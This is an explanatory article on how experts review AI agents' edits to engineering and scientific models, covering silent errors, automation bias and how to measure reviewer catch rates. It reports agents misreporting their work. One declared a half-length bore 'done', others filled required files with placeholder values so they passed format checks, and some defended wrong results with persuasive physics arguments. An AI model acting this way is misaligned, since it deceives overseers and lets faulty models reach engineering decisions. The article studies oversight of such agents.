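# Expert review of AI agents that edit scientific and engineering models: when it catches errors and when it is a rubber stamp

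## How an agent edits a technical model and where the expert comes in

A technical model is a scientific or engineering representation that people compute with, such as a simulation of a factory line, a stress calculation for a bracket, a part in computer-aided design (CAD) software or a spreadsheet that calculates beam sizes from loads. For decades, experts changed these models by hand, through the menus or scripting language of a specialist program. Now an expert can describe a change in a sentence and have an agent make it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and acting on their results. The expert must then look at the change, or edit, and accept or reject it.

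In *Engineers as ‘directors’ and chatbots editing designs* (2026), a news report from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, Jon Stevenson of the software firm PTC predicts that engineers will direct their software instead of operating it, and that validation will become the most critical step in engineering. Stevenson has a commercial interest in this prediction, but measurements of speed are consistent with it. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) built two small factory models by hand in 12 to 14.5 minutes each, while an agent typically finished the same tasks in about a minute and a half. An expert who checks such a model as carefully as they would have built it is therefore the slowest part of the process.

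### The parts of a technical model

Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, give an example small enough to take apart. They asked a language model for a finite element model of a cube under compression, and it returned a script of 193 lines. (The finite element method divides a body into many small elements and solves the equations of mechanics for all of them together.)

A model's structure is the things in it and the connections between them. In this example, it consists of a cube, a material and two named faces. In Simulink, a MathWorks program for drawing systems as diagrams, it consists of blocks and the lines between them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (2026) explains that system dynamics models consist of stocks (quantities that accumulate), flows (the rates that fill or drain them) and causal loops (the feedback between stocks and flows).

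Parameters are the numbers that describe the object being modeled. The cube has an edge of 10 mm and the stiffness of steel, 200,000 megapascals (MPa). Boundary conditions describe how the outside world acts on the model. The script holds the bottom face still in all three directions and pushes the top face down by 0.5 mm. Solver settings control the computation. They include the type and size of the elements and, in a simulation that runs through time, the time step.

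Abaqus, the program that runs this script, stores numbers without units, so the user has to keep the units consistent. If the model uses megapascals and someone enters 200, meaning gigapascals, the cube will be a thousand times too soft and Abaqus will give no warning.

The language model supplied all of these numbers, none of which were in the request, and they are a poor match for each other. Squeezing a 10 mm cube by 0.5 mm is a strain of 5 percent, and steel of that stiffness, if it stayed elastic, would carry a stress of roughly 10,000 MPa. Abaqus would still compute an answer, even though ordinary structural steel yields at a thirtieth or a fortieth of that stress.

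### Why editing a model differs from editing text

A single wrong number in a model can spoil every result, because the solver uses all the numbers together. In one of Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's tasks, four machines stand in a row, with room for three parts between each machine and the next. They need on average 3.3, 4.3, 3.0 and 3.7 minutes per part. The second machine is the slowest, so the line can never deliver more than about 14 parts an hour. Reducing its time to 3.0 minutes raises that limit to about 16. The fourth machine then becomes the bottleneck, the first spends less time waiting for space, and the utilisation of every machine changes.

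An agent can enter the right number in the wrong field. The processing times in this line vary at random, and software can describe them by a mean time or by a rate in parts per minute. If the agent enters the second machine's mean time, 4.3, as a rate, the machine takes an average of 14 seconds per part. People make this mistake too. The first author typed a mean into the rate field in both hand-built models and had to correct it.

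Errors can also go unnoticed while the model grows. In one MarkovSim run, two construction steps used different units, and the mismatch became apparent only when the agent extracted the results. By then nearly the whole model depended on it, and the attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer.

So an edit can go wrong by failing to do what the instruction asked, or by doing something else besides. *CADEngBench* (2026), a set of tests for CAD agents, covers both in its definition of a correct edit. The edited part C must build, and it must satisfy

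pass(C) = T(C) ∧ r₁(C) ∧ … ∧ rₙ(C),

where T measures whether the requested change is there, each r measures a property that should have stayed as it was, and ∧ means "and". One failed check fails the edit. The checks measure the finished geometry and ignore the wording of the code, so two quite different scripts can both pass. People who design a test can write the list of r's in advance. A reviewer at work seldom has such a list, and must know or guess what the edit had no business touching.

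### From a sentence to a changed model

Agents now exist for most families of technical model. MarkovSim operates Abaqus for finite element analysis. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's simulator, SimuLean, lets an agent build discrete-event simulations, which jump from one event to the next, such as a part leaving a machine. Anthropic's *Autodesk Fusion* (2026) documents a connection that lets the company's model, Claude, create and change geometry in a running session of Fusion, Autodesk's CAD program. MathWorks' *Simulink Agentic Toolkit* gives agents tools for reading, editing and testing Simulink diagrams. In *ChatXmile*, a language model revises a system dynamics model file, then rule-based software checks the model's units and structure and runs a trial simulation. The Fusion and Simulink connections are available to users of those programs, while the other three systems come from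 research.

Suppose an engineer has the cube model open and writes, "Let the bottom face spread sideways instead of holding it fixed." MarkovSim builds models from scratch, but it does so in steps, and each step edits the model from the previous step. Its procedure can therefore illustrate how an agent handles such a request.

The agent first has to read both the model and the sentence. It sees the model differently from the engineer. MarkovSim gives its agent an inventory of names (parts, materials, loads), and the agent queries Abaqus for anything else. *SimuAgent* (Liang and Zhao, 2026) converts a Simulink diagram into a compact list of blocks, key parameters and connections, and discards the layout. In the paper's example, this cut the text the language model had to read from about 43,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 2,700.

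Written instructions can be ambiguous, some more than others. Sun and Sha (2026), in *LLM4CAD-Editor*, distinguish instructions at the level of a parameter, an operation and a function. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average overlap between their system's output and the target shape was 0.935 for parameter edits and 0.708 for functional ones. Instructions with exact dimensions can still be ambiguous. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had a practising engineer and an automatic grader judge the same L-shaped brackets against the same specification. It gave a base of 60 by 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick, but left open whether the wall stood on the base or beside it. The correct depth of the bracket was 40 mm according to the grader and 48 mm according to the engineer.

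The cube request also omits a constraint that the model needs. The script pushes the top face down but leaves it free to move sideways. If the bottom face is freed too, nothing stops the whole cube from sliding or turning, and a static solver has no unique solution to find. A competent edit frees the bottom face and also pins a point or two to prevent this motion.

MarkovSim then plans the edit in steps, writing for each one an objective, an approach (the operations and the values they need) and a verification (a way to tell that the step has worked). The agent writes a short script and calls Abaqus to run it on a temporary copy of the model. It then checks the result in two layers. The runtime layer checks whether the commands ran. The physical layer compares the copy with what the step intended. For this, the agent reads properties such as the number of elements from the copy and renders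 an image to see, for instance, which way a load points. If both layers pass, the agent applies the change to the model itself. If not, it writes a diagnosis and tries again. In a benchmark problem on a hemispherical shell, the step that named the edges and points for later use took four attempts, and one run on that problem took 789 calls to the language model.

Finally, the solver runs and the agent reports, in detail that varies greatly between studies. Rodrigues and colleagues asked their agents for little more than the word "done" and a confidence between 0 and 1. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), the agent submits every candidate design with its reasons and a prediction of the main results, then ends with a summary and a list of changes it wanted but could not express. A reviewer can compare the result with a prediction written before the run. But any report is the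 agent's own account, and the agent can report success despite a silent error, which is an error in a model that still builds, runs and gives plausible results.

### Five points at which a person can be asked

An agent can stop and ask a person at five points between the user's request and the final report. A system may use only some of these points. MarkovSim, for example, stops for approval of the specification and the plan, and again at some of the steps.

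At the specification stage, before any model or edit exists, the reviewer sees a fuller version of the request, with the gaps either filled in or turned into questions. When MarkovSim's agent received the original cube request, it returned seven numbered points, including the edge length, the material and whether the bottom face should be fully fixed or only held vertically. A reviewer can judge from this whether the agent has understood what the user intended, but not yet whether it can carry that out.

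The plan shows the reviewer which operations, equations, assumptions and values the agent intends to use. On the MathWorks blog, an engineer describes asking an agent for a plan to simulate the disc brakes of an average sedan. The agent produced a document with a diagram, the equations for each component and a parameter list. The engineer sent it back two or three times, among other things to add a simple model of the moving car, and only then let the agent start building. With a plan, the reviewer can spot a bad modelling choice while it is still easy to change, but the agent may later depart from the plan, or a plan that looks sound may fail in the solver.

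An agent can also ask before each action. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which language models call outside software, recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call and that the application show the call's inputs first. The reviewer sees one command and its values in full, such as the command that frees the bottom face of the cube, but little context. SimuLean's commands use factory terms (add a machine, connect it, set its speed), which are easier to judge at a glance than a block of program code. One of the tested agents needed a median of 49 of these commands per model. The reviewer can also learn from the sequence of calls. The MathWorks engineer noticed that in long sessions the agent sometimes switched from the dedicated editing tools to general-purpose code, and advises users to interrupt it when that happens.

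After the edit, the reviewer sees the changed model, including the geometry or diagram, the new values and the results of any automatic checks. The reviewer can compare it with the old version if that was kept. The tool in *Controllable CAD Generation and Interactive Editing of Fluid Rotors* (2026) overrides only the value that the user asked to change, preserves the rest and saves the result as a new version. In a live Fusion session, the commands act on the open design and the user sees the result immediately, so the reviewer sees only the changed model unless someone has kept a copy. Cabot (2026), in *Vibe-driven model-based engineering*, argues for keeping an explicit model that people can validate before anything is built from it, with a record of who proposed and who approved each change. Cabot is writing about software models, but the advice applies just as well to finite element models.

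The last point is the release of results, when someone decides whether others may act on the numbers. Vendors tend to place the expert here. According to CIMdata's *MathWorks Enables AI Agents to Execute and Validate Engineering Workflows within MATLAB* (2026), MathWorks' July 2026 announcement says engineers "remain responsible for validating results". Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira likewise leave the modeller to set the question, make the decision and compare the model with the real factory. At this point the reviewer sees plots, key figures and the agent's report, which show the effects of the edit but may not show its details. Sometimes the effects are enough to judge the result. With the bottom face free to spread, the stress in the cube should be the same everywhere and equal to stiffness times strain, 200,000 × 0.05 = 10,000 MPa. An engineer can check that on paper, but most models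 have no check this simple.

### Human in the loop, rubber-stamping and automation bias

All these arrangements are usually called "human in the loop". Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, use the term for designs that build human oversight, intervention and collaboration into an automated decision system at strategic points. For a technical model, human-in-the-loop review means that a person must accept an edit, or some stage of it, before the work continues. Idriss (2026), in *Fusion Comes to Claude for Creative Work*, assures Autodesk's customers that they stay "in control", meaning that they direct the assistant and decide which data it can access. This is a weaker assurance, because customers can do both without ever inspecting an edit.

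Including a person in the loop doesn't determine what they do there. Wagner and colleagues ask which options the person has, what data they receive and whether they have enough time. Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have revealed an error. Speed is a poor guide to whether someone is rubber-stamping, because an expert can sometimes confirm that a boundary condition is right at a glance, while ten minutes spent on plots that would look the same with or without an error can't reveal it. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, makes a similar distinction in *Meaningful human involvement* for automated decisions about people, such as job applicants. It says human involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. Under British law, a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated.

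Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. It is one of several causes of rubber-stamping. Another is a lack of information. A reviewer who is given only a stress plot and an "accept" button cannot check the boundary conditions, so their approval is a rubber stamp even if they doubt those conditions.

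## The errors agents leave in models that still run

A slightly wrong number in a technical model is often more dangerous than a badly wrong one. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of the time step in a simulation of moving atoms. Suppose the user asks for 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent uses a step of 1, the run takes longer but the results are sound. If it uses 10, the simulation crashes, so the error is obvious without a reviewer. If it uses 3, the simulation finishes and the data look reasonable, but the thermodynamics are wrong.

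The 3-femtosecond run is the one that needs a reviewer. The rate at which agents leave such silent errors varies widely with the task, the language model and the strictness of the grading, so a reviewer can learn more from the errors themselves than from their rates.

### Thirty wrong factory models

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tested the factory simulator SimuLean with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They wrote 18 tasks and, for each task, built an independent reference model of the same system. They graded the agents' final models and ignored what the agents reported. To count as valid, a model had to match the reference within 5 percent on throughput and utilisation, and within 15 percent on queue contents and waiting times.

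Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model and six produced no model because the agent ran out of tokens. The other 30 were silent errors, in which the model built but was not valid.

Half of the silent errors (15) were the same mistake on the same task, in which an operator who serves two stations takes a break. The agent stopped the stations for the break but not the operator. If the break began while a part was being processed, the operator stayed assigned to that part, and the simulator counted the break as working time. The operator's utilisation was reported as 0.94 instead of 0.88, while the throughput and the queues were correct. A reviewer who looked at the line's output would have found nothing wrong, and a manager who read the 0.94 might have concluded that the operator had no time to spare.

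SimuLean was part of the cause, because it had no calendar for operators and the agents had to improvise. The wording of the instructions also mattered. Opus 5.5 got all three attempts right when it programmed the same task from scratch in Python, with instructions that defined utilisation as time "busy working on a part".

Nine errors came from one sentence in a task, which stated that "demand has doubled." The model supplied for the agents to change already included the doubled demand, and all nine attempts doubled it again. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira attribute these errors to an ambiguous specification, which seems fair to the agents. Still, people often write sentences like this at work, and no agent in the study asked a question.

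Three errors concerned time units. One agent left the simulator's clock in its default unit although the task gave times in minutes, and two others read minutes as hours. Those two were looking for the best way to divide storage space between machines, and both found it even though the throughput in their models was 60 times too low. Anyone who knew the factory would have rejected that throughput at a glance.

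In two attempts, the agent added a priority rule that was not in the specification. In the last of the 30, it modelled how a forklift handles loads differently from the specification.

The overall rate of 12 percent doesn't mean much, since two of the 18 tasks account for 24 of the 30 errors. On the other 16 tasks, agents made six silent errors in 216 attempts, or just under 3 percent. Agents tended to repeat the same mistake on a task, and this pattern probably carries over to other work. They made the operator mistake in 15 of 18 attempts and the demand mistake in all nine, so comparing the answers from two runs would usually have shown agreement.

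Larger models leave more room for such errors. Six agents each built a SimuLean model of a robotised welding workshop from the same specification of about 2,400 words. Their answers ranged from 4.86 to 5.12 working days per finished structure. Three of the agents had merged similar workstations into one, and their models gave the longer times, but nothing in any model revealed this. Each was internally consistent and came with a plausible report. People leave silent errors too. The published model of this workshop, which experts had built, occupied the wrong crane during one operation and gave 4.84 days instead of 4.98.

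### Parts that agents reported as done

The CAD tests by Rodrigues and colleagues show how reliable an agent's own report is. The researchers gave 13 specifications for mechanical parts to four language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max. Most of the runs date from June 2026, and newer versions have since replaced at least the first three models. In the simplest arrangement, called single-shot, the agent writes the code for the part once and never sees the result.

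Single-shot agents claimed completion on 153 of 156 attempts. Of those 153 parts, 98 were right and 33 were not valid solids, which any CAD program would reveal. The other 22 were valid solids that failed at least one check of their dimensions or features. These silent failures made up 14.1 percent of all attempts. Requiring the agent to see measurements of the part before claiming completion cut that rate to 3.2 percent.

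The rate fell as models got stronger, from 21 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 10 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 8 percent for Qwen3.7-Max. Current models would probably do even better on these standard parts, such as flanges, washers and bushings.

These errors were well outside tolerance. When Rodrigues and colleagues halved every tolerance, no verdict changed. One agent produced a plate 8 mm thick with four holes only 5 mm deep, which looks much like the correct plate from above. Another agent, which did see measurements, made a bushing with a bore 15 mm long instead of 30 mm. It noted that the bore was half the required length, then reported the part as done with a confidence of 0.60.

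Two of the 13 tasks asked agents to change an existing part instead of making a new one, and agents made no silent errors on either. This is encouraging for reviewers of edits, but it rests on two short tasks, and tests on models of buildings gave less encouraging results. These models record each object's shape, what it is and how it connects to other objects. An agent that moves a window must also move the opening in the wall.

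*BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 324 edits of this kind. The best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 69 out of 100 for geometry, 42 for the types and properties of objects and 38 for the relations between them. No language model got more than 3.4 percent of the edits entirely right. The grading was strict, because it compared each edit with a single hand-made answer, and all seven language models are now several months old. But the gap between the scores still matters for review, because geometry is the part reviewers can see. For example, a door can be in the right place without belonging to its wall, and two beams can seem to touch when they don't.

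*BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) reports a best result of 50.2 percent in a related test with 100 tasks, and notes that agents reached some of the correct outputs by flawed reasoning. A reviewer who finds one edit correct therefore has less reason to trust the next one than it may seem.

### An expert who read the specification differently

An engineer checked Rodrigues and colleagues' automatic grader by judging 81 of the parts without seeing the grader's results. The engineer's judgment differed from the grader's result on 14 parts, and 10 of those were attempts at the L-shaped bracket.

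The bracket is 40 mm deep if its wall stands on the base and 48 mm deep if the wall stands beside it. Rodrigues and colleagues defend the grader's answer of 40 mm on the grounds that engineers normally give the legs of an angle bracket as overall lengths and that the specification called the wall's height an "overall height". The engineer nevertheless read the depth as 48 mm.

The bracket accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the main experiment across all arrangements, and the engineer would have passed nine of those 13. Excluding the bracket lowers the single-shot rate from 14.1 to 11.1 percent.

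An expert who reviews an edit that someone else requested can have good professional reasons to approve a part that is wrong for its user, or to reject one that is right.

### One description, several valid models

A description of an oil reservoir simulation can leave far more choices open than a description of a bracket with one disputed dimension. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) studied these open choices with JutulGPT, an agent they built at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and operated a simulator of flow through porous rock.

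The request was for a model of a reservoir with three layers of rock bent into a dome, four water-injection wells at the corners and three wells that produce oil. The agent first asked about details the request left open, such as the rock's porosity and the fluids' viscosity. It logged its assumptions, built the model and ran it through ten simulated years.

Next, the agent described the finished model in detailed instructions for rebuilding it, a technical report and a short journal-style paragraph. Three fresh agents each received one of these texts and nothing else. All three built models that ran and gave plausible results, but none reproduced the original exactly.

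The most instructive difference was in compressibility, which is how much a fluid's density rises under pressure. The first agent had called a simulator function that makes fluids compressible by default. It had never treated this as a choice, so it was missing from both the agent's log and the report. The agent that worked from the report set compressibility to zero.

Both settings are physically valid and fit the same description. In the compressible model, oil and water are closer in density at reservoir pressure, and the water advances in a mixed, patchy pattern. In the incompressible model, the water sinks quickly and runs along the bottom layer, under the oil. The two models could lead an engineer to quite different conclusions about how much oil the water will push out.

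The agent given the short paragraph also set compressibility to zero. It put the producing wells in different places and gave the dome a different shape, which changed the volume of the pores in the rock. Because the request was to inject one pore volume of water, the amount of water injected changed too. Even with the detailed instructions, which fixed the random number generator's seed, the new agent got different rock because it drew the numbers in a different order.

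The simulator's safeguards could not catch these errors. A run completes only if it conserves mass and solves the equations within set tolerances, and all of these models met both conditions.

A reviewer can see the agent's decisions in the assumption log, but not the simulator defaults it accepted without making a decision. In *Talking to your simulator* (2026), Lie, Torben and colleagues argue that better agents will make fewer explicit mistakes but not automatically fewer tacit ones, because the tacit ones come from the gap between the description and the simulator. This limit is probably not permanent, since an agent could in principle ask about each default, and the SINTEF team suggests something similar.

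People have the same difficulty. Lie and colleagues cite a comparison in which 18 teams simulated underground carbon dioxide storage from an unusually detailed description. The teams' unreported choices affected the results at least as much as the choices they reported.

Clearer instructions help. In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 models real tasks from building engineering. The agents averaged 27 out of 100 with the engineers' original requests and 75 with clarified ones. Much of this gain came from instructions about the form of the answer, such as asking for seven daily files instead of one, so it overstates how often requests are scientifically ambiguous.

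### Repairs that turn crashes into silent errors

An agent that gets an error message usually tries again, which can make a reviewer's job harder. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) tested six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, on writing scripts to analyse a climate model's output. Of the 168 scripts, nine were right, 111 crashed, 21 gave visibly wrong results and 27 were silently wrong.

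The researchers then returned the error messages to the language models, up to three times for each crash. After this, 61 of the crashed scripts ran, but only six were right. Another 16 were visibly wrong and 39 were silently wrong, which raised the total of silent failures from 27 to 66. An error message describes why the program stopped, not whether the method is sound, so the agent fixes the crash and doesn't change the method.

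One of GPT-5's silent failures was a polished chart of the water balance of six river basins. The script ignored that coastal grid cells are partly sea, which shifted the averages by 1 to 2 percent, an error that would hardly matter for some purposes. Zhou and colleagues required the numbers to match theirs exactly, so their failure rates are on the high side. They also tested analysis scripts, not edits to a model. Their finding that different language models make the same mistakes is harder to discount. In one task, five of the six language models averaged daily river flows over each month before looking for extremes, which flattens the extremes. Asking a second language model for its answer would probably have confirmed the mistake.

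In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in finite element models. They had agents repair the input files for 220 problems using only error messages. With each of the three main language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash), 39 to 40 percent of the cases ran but departed substantially from the intended physics. Typical faults were a wrong boundary condition, source term or starting state. A case counted as running if it went two seconds without an error, so some of these might have crashed later.

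Song and colleagues also point out that a language model can explain the physics correctly and still leave a term out of the input file, so a reviewer who has read only the explanation has not checked the model. Asking for more explanation may even make things worse. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defended wrong results with sophisticated, consistent physical arguments, and further prompting only strengthened their defence.

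Agents sometimes report results that did not come from a simulation. In nine runs of the Buildrix tests, agents that could not reach a weather service filled the required files with placeholder values, and the files passed the format checks.

### A demand increase applied twice

A small calculation shows why the doubled-demand error is hard to see. A station can serve 10 jobs an hour. Demand has risen by 10 percent, from 8 jobs an hour to 8.8, and a colleague has already entered 8.8 in the model. An engineer then tells the agent, "Demand has risen by 10 percent. Update the model." The agent raises the 8.8 by another 10 percent, to 9.68, which is still below the station's capacity.

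If jobs arrive at random and service times vary at random (with an exponential distribution), the mean time a job spends at the station, waiting included, is

W = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

| | Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean time W | Jobs present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old demand | 8 | 0.80 | 0.5 hours | 4 |
| Correct model | 8.8 | 0.88 | 0.83 hours | 7.3 |
| Agent's model | 9.68 | 0.97 | 3.125 hours | 30.25 |

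An arrival rate that is 10 percent too high makes W, the time at the station, almost four times as long as it should be. W depends on the gap between the service rate and the arrival rate, and the agent's error reduces that gap from 1.2 to 0.32.

The model still runs, since the arrival rate of 9.68 is less than 10. It also satisfies Little's law, which states that the number of jobs present equals the arrival rate times W (9.68 × 3.125 = 30.25). The law holds for any stable queue, so satisfying it doesn't show that the arrival rate is correct.

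Comparing the model before and after the edit makes the error harder to catch, because arrivals rise from 8.8 to 9.68 jobs an hour, exactly the 10 percent that the engineer asked for. The long wait might make a reviewer suspicious, but one who expects higher demand to cause congestion could easily accept it. A larger error would be easier to catch. If demand had risen by 20 percent and the agent had applied the rise twice, 11.52 jobs an hour would arrive at a station that can serve 10, and the queue would grow for as long as the simulation ran.

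### What a machine could detect

To catch this error, someone has to know that actual demand is 8.8. If the engineer had written "set demand to 8.8 jobs an hour", a short program could have compared that number with the model. So whether a program can catch the same error easily or not at all depends on what people have written down.

Some errors contradict the model itself, and a program can look for them without any instruction. For example, to find the operator who works through the break, it only has to check whether anyone is busy at a station that has stopped.

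Other errors contradict the instruction, such as reading minutes as hours, making holes that stop short, or leaving a term out of an equation. Software can detect these once someone has turned the instruction into a list of exact requirements, as Song and colleagues did for equations and Rodrigues and colleagues did for parts. Writing that list takes domain knowledge, and an error in it will carry over into every check. What an agent adds is harder to catch than what it leaves out, because few people would think to write down that a factory has no priority rule.

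The demand figure, the depth of the bracket and the compressibility of the oil are different, because neither the model nor the instruction settles them. The demand figure needs a reviewer who knows the factory, who may not be the best simulation expert available. The bracket needs to be reviewed by whoever ordered it. The person who asked for the oil model may never have thought about compressibility. In that case the expert has to decide how to treat it, and can do so only if something in the review raises the question.

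## How to tell a working review from a rubber stamp

The approval rate, the share of all edits that the reviewer accepts, is the easiest thing to measure about a review. A very high rate is not enough to show that the review is a rubber stamp, nor is a lower one enough to show that it works.

### Two reviews with the same approval rate

Let p be the share of edits that are wrong, c the catch rate (the share of wrong edits that the reviewer rejects) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of correct edits that the reviewer rejects). The approval rate is then

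A = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where the first term is the errors that get through and the second is the correct edits that the reviewer accepts. The share of approved edits that are wrong is p(1 − c)/A.

Suppose two firms each send 1,000 edits to a reviewer. At the first firm, 3 percent of the edits are wrong (p = 0.03). The reviewer catches all of them (c = 1) and rejects no correct ones (f = 0), so 970 edits are approved, all of them correct. At the second firm, 14 percent are wrong (p = 0.14). The reviewer catches 19 of the 140 wrong edits (c = 0.136) and rejects 11 of the 860 correct ones (f = 0.013). This reviewer also approves 970 edits, but 121 of them, about one in eight, are wrong.

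Both firms are realistic, since Rodrigues and colleagues' CAD agents had similar silent-failure rates with and without measurements of their parts. Without any review, 14 percent of the second firm's edits would have gone out wrong, so its reviewer achieves very little. Both reviewers approve 97 percent of edits, so the approval rate cannot show which one is rubber-stamping.

The approval rate, A, becomes more useful once someone knows p, the share of edits that are wrong, from another source, such as a careful recheck of a random sample. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of edits they reject, so the share of errors they catch, c, is at most (1 − A)/p. At the second firm, that is 0.03/0.14, or 21 percent. Even if every rejected edit was wrong, reviewers approved almost four in five of the wrong edits.

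### Sensitivity and criterion

A catch rate can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgments made on uncertain evidence, therefore measures a reviewer's sensitivity and criterion separately. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong edits from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting an edit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check AI recommendations, points out that a single accuracy score cannot show whether an overseer has become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or only more suspicious.

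The theory supposes that every edit arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong edits arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds the criterion. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds, sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the formula:

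d′ = z(c) − z(f),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer rejects wrong edits no more often than right ones.

The second firm's reviewer has a d′ of about 1.1, which is weak but well above zero. The table shows what would happen if the same person became more willing to reject, or if their sensitivity improved instead.

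| | Correct edits rejected (f) | Wrong edits caught (c) | Approval rate | Approved edits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second firm's reviewer, d′ = 1.1 | 1.3% | 13.6% | 97% | 12.5% |
| Readier to reject | 10% | 44% | 85% | 9.2% |
| Readier still | 29% | 71% | 65% | 6.1% |
| Better sensitivity, d′ = 3 | 1.3% | 78% | 88% | 3.5% |

How much evidence a reviewer should need before rejecting an edit depends on how common errors are and how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless rejection. If 3 percent of edits are wrong and both mistakes are equally harmful, the reviewer should reject only when the evidence is at least 0.97/0.03, or about 32, times as likely to come from a wrong edit as from a right one. If a missed error does a hundred times as much harm as a needless rejection, the threshold drops to about a third, and the reviewer should reject even some edits that look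 more right than wrong. A high approval rate can therefore be good policy when errors are rare and do little harm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of people who take advice from an AI system. A general readiness to accept the advice improves their decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can make their decisions worse when it is less accurate.

The table probably makes the stricter reviewer look better than it should. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 airport screeners to report bags more readily, d′ fell, although the instruction shouldn't have changed how well they could tell bags with prohibited items from harmless ones. This is probably because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, so the two bell curves differ in width. In a second experiment, with 124 screeners, the curve for bags with prohibited items was about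 twice as wide as the one for harmless bags.

Wrong edits also vary widely, from a throughput 60 times too low to a fluid property that nobody mentioned. With a curve twice as wide, the reviewer in the third row would catch 39 percent of the errors instead of 71 percent. A reviewer who notices only blatant errors gains less by becoming stricter. Reporting c and f separately is safer than relying on d′ alone.

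### What fatigue, training and better evidence change

When errors are rare, people become reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of visual searches for rare targets and for targets present about half the time. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people required before reporting one) rose by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true effect may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Reading a model is a different task from searching an image, but if the effect carries over, reviewers will object less readily as agents improve and errors become rarer.

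The effect of fatigue is harder to interpret. People catch fewer targets as a long watch goes on, which could mean lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. *Beyond detection rate* explains that false alarms can distinguish the two, because they become more common when sensitivity falls and rarer when the criterion rises. But false alarms have almost no room to fall if they are rare at the start, as when a reviewer rejects only one correct edit in a hundred.

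*The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, describes an experiment that used near misses to get around this problem. Participants watched for words naming four-legged creatures, and some of the other words named creatures without four legs. On the targets and near misses alone, participants grew more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Other experiments do find a loss of sensitivity. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, participants lost sensitivity and became more reluctant to respond during an 18-minute task. Both changes were smaller in a group that received regular feedback on its performance. So fatigue can probably affect both sensitivity and willingness to respond, and a drop in the catch rate alone won't show which has changed.

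Training can raise sensitivity. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* trained novices to recognize 14 categories of harmless objects instead of prohibited ones, and they became better at telling safe bags from dangerous ones. The equivalent for model review would be studying many sound models, not only a list of known mistakes.

Better evidence can also raise sensitivity if it contains a sign of the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a cue is accessible to the overseer from whether the overseer can detect it. If an error leaves no trace in the material on screen, a reviewer's d′ for that error is zero, however rested or well trained the reviewer is. Extra material may also shift the criterion without raising sensitivity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI recommendation can change how much evidence people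 consider sufficient while their overall performance stays the same.

### How to seed errors

To measure a catch rate, someone has to know which edits are wrong before the reviewer sees them. The most direct way is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, among the real edits and count how many the reviewer rejects.

The best source of realistic seeded errors is the record of errors that agents have already made, such as a demand increase applied twice or a mean time entered as a rate. The mix should resemble the real one, because a batch of crude unit mistakes would make the review look better than it is. It should also be varied, because a reviewer who meets only seeded unit errors may become good at catching those and little else. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for two types of target at once. When one type was four times as common as the other, they missed 5 percent of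 the common type and 37.5 percent of the rare one, though the rare type was also somewhat harder to find.

Each seeded edit has to be wrong beyond dispute, so the L-shaped bracket with the disputed depth would be a bad choice. A second expert should confirm that the edit is wrong and that the reviewer will receive enough information to notice. If the reviewer lacks that information, a miss reflects the design of the review and not the reviewer's effort.

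*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on scientific work. The researchers prepared 36 errors, had a language model work them into an agent-written research paper, and gave the paper and its code to eight machine-learning researchers, half of whom had help from auditing agents. Reviewers had to record where each error was and explain it, which helps to separate real catches from lucky objections. But they knew their task was to find errors and had an hour to do it, so the test measures what experts can find when they are looking, which may be much more than they find in routine reviews.

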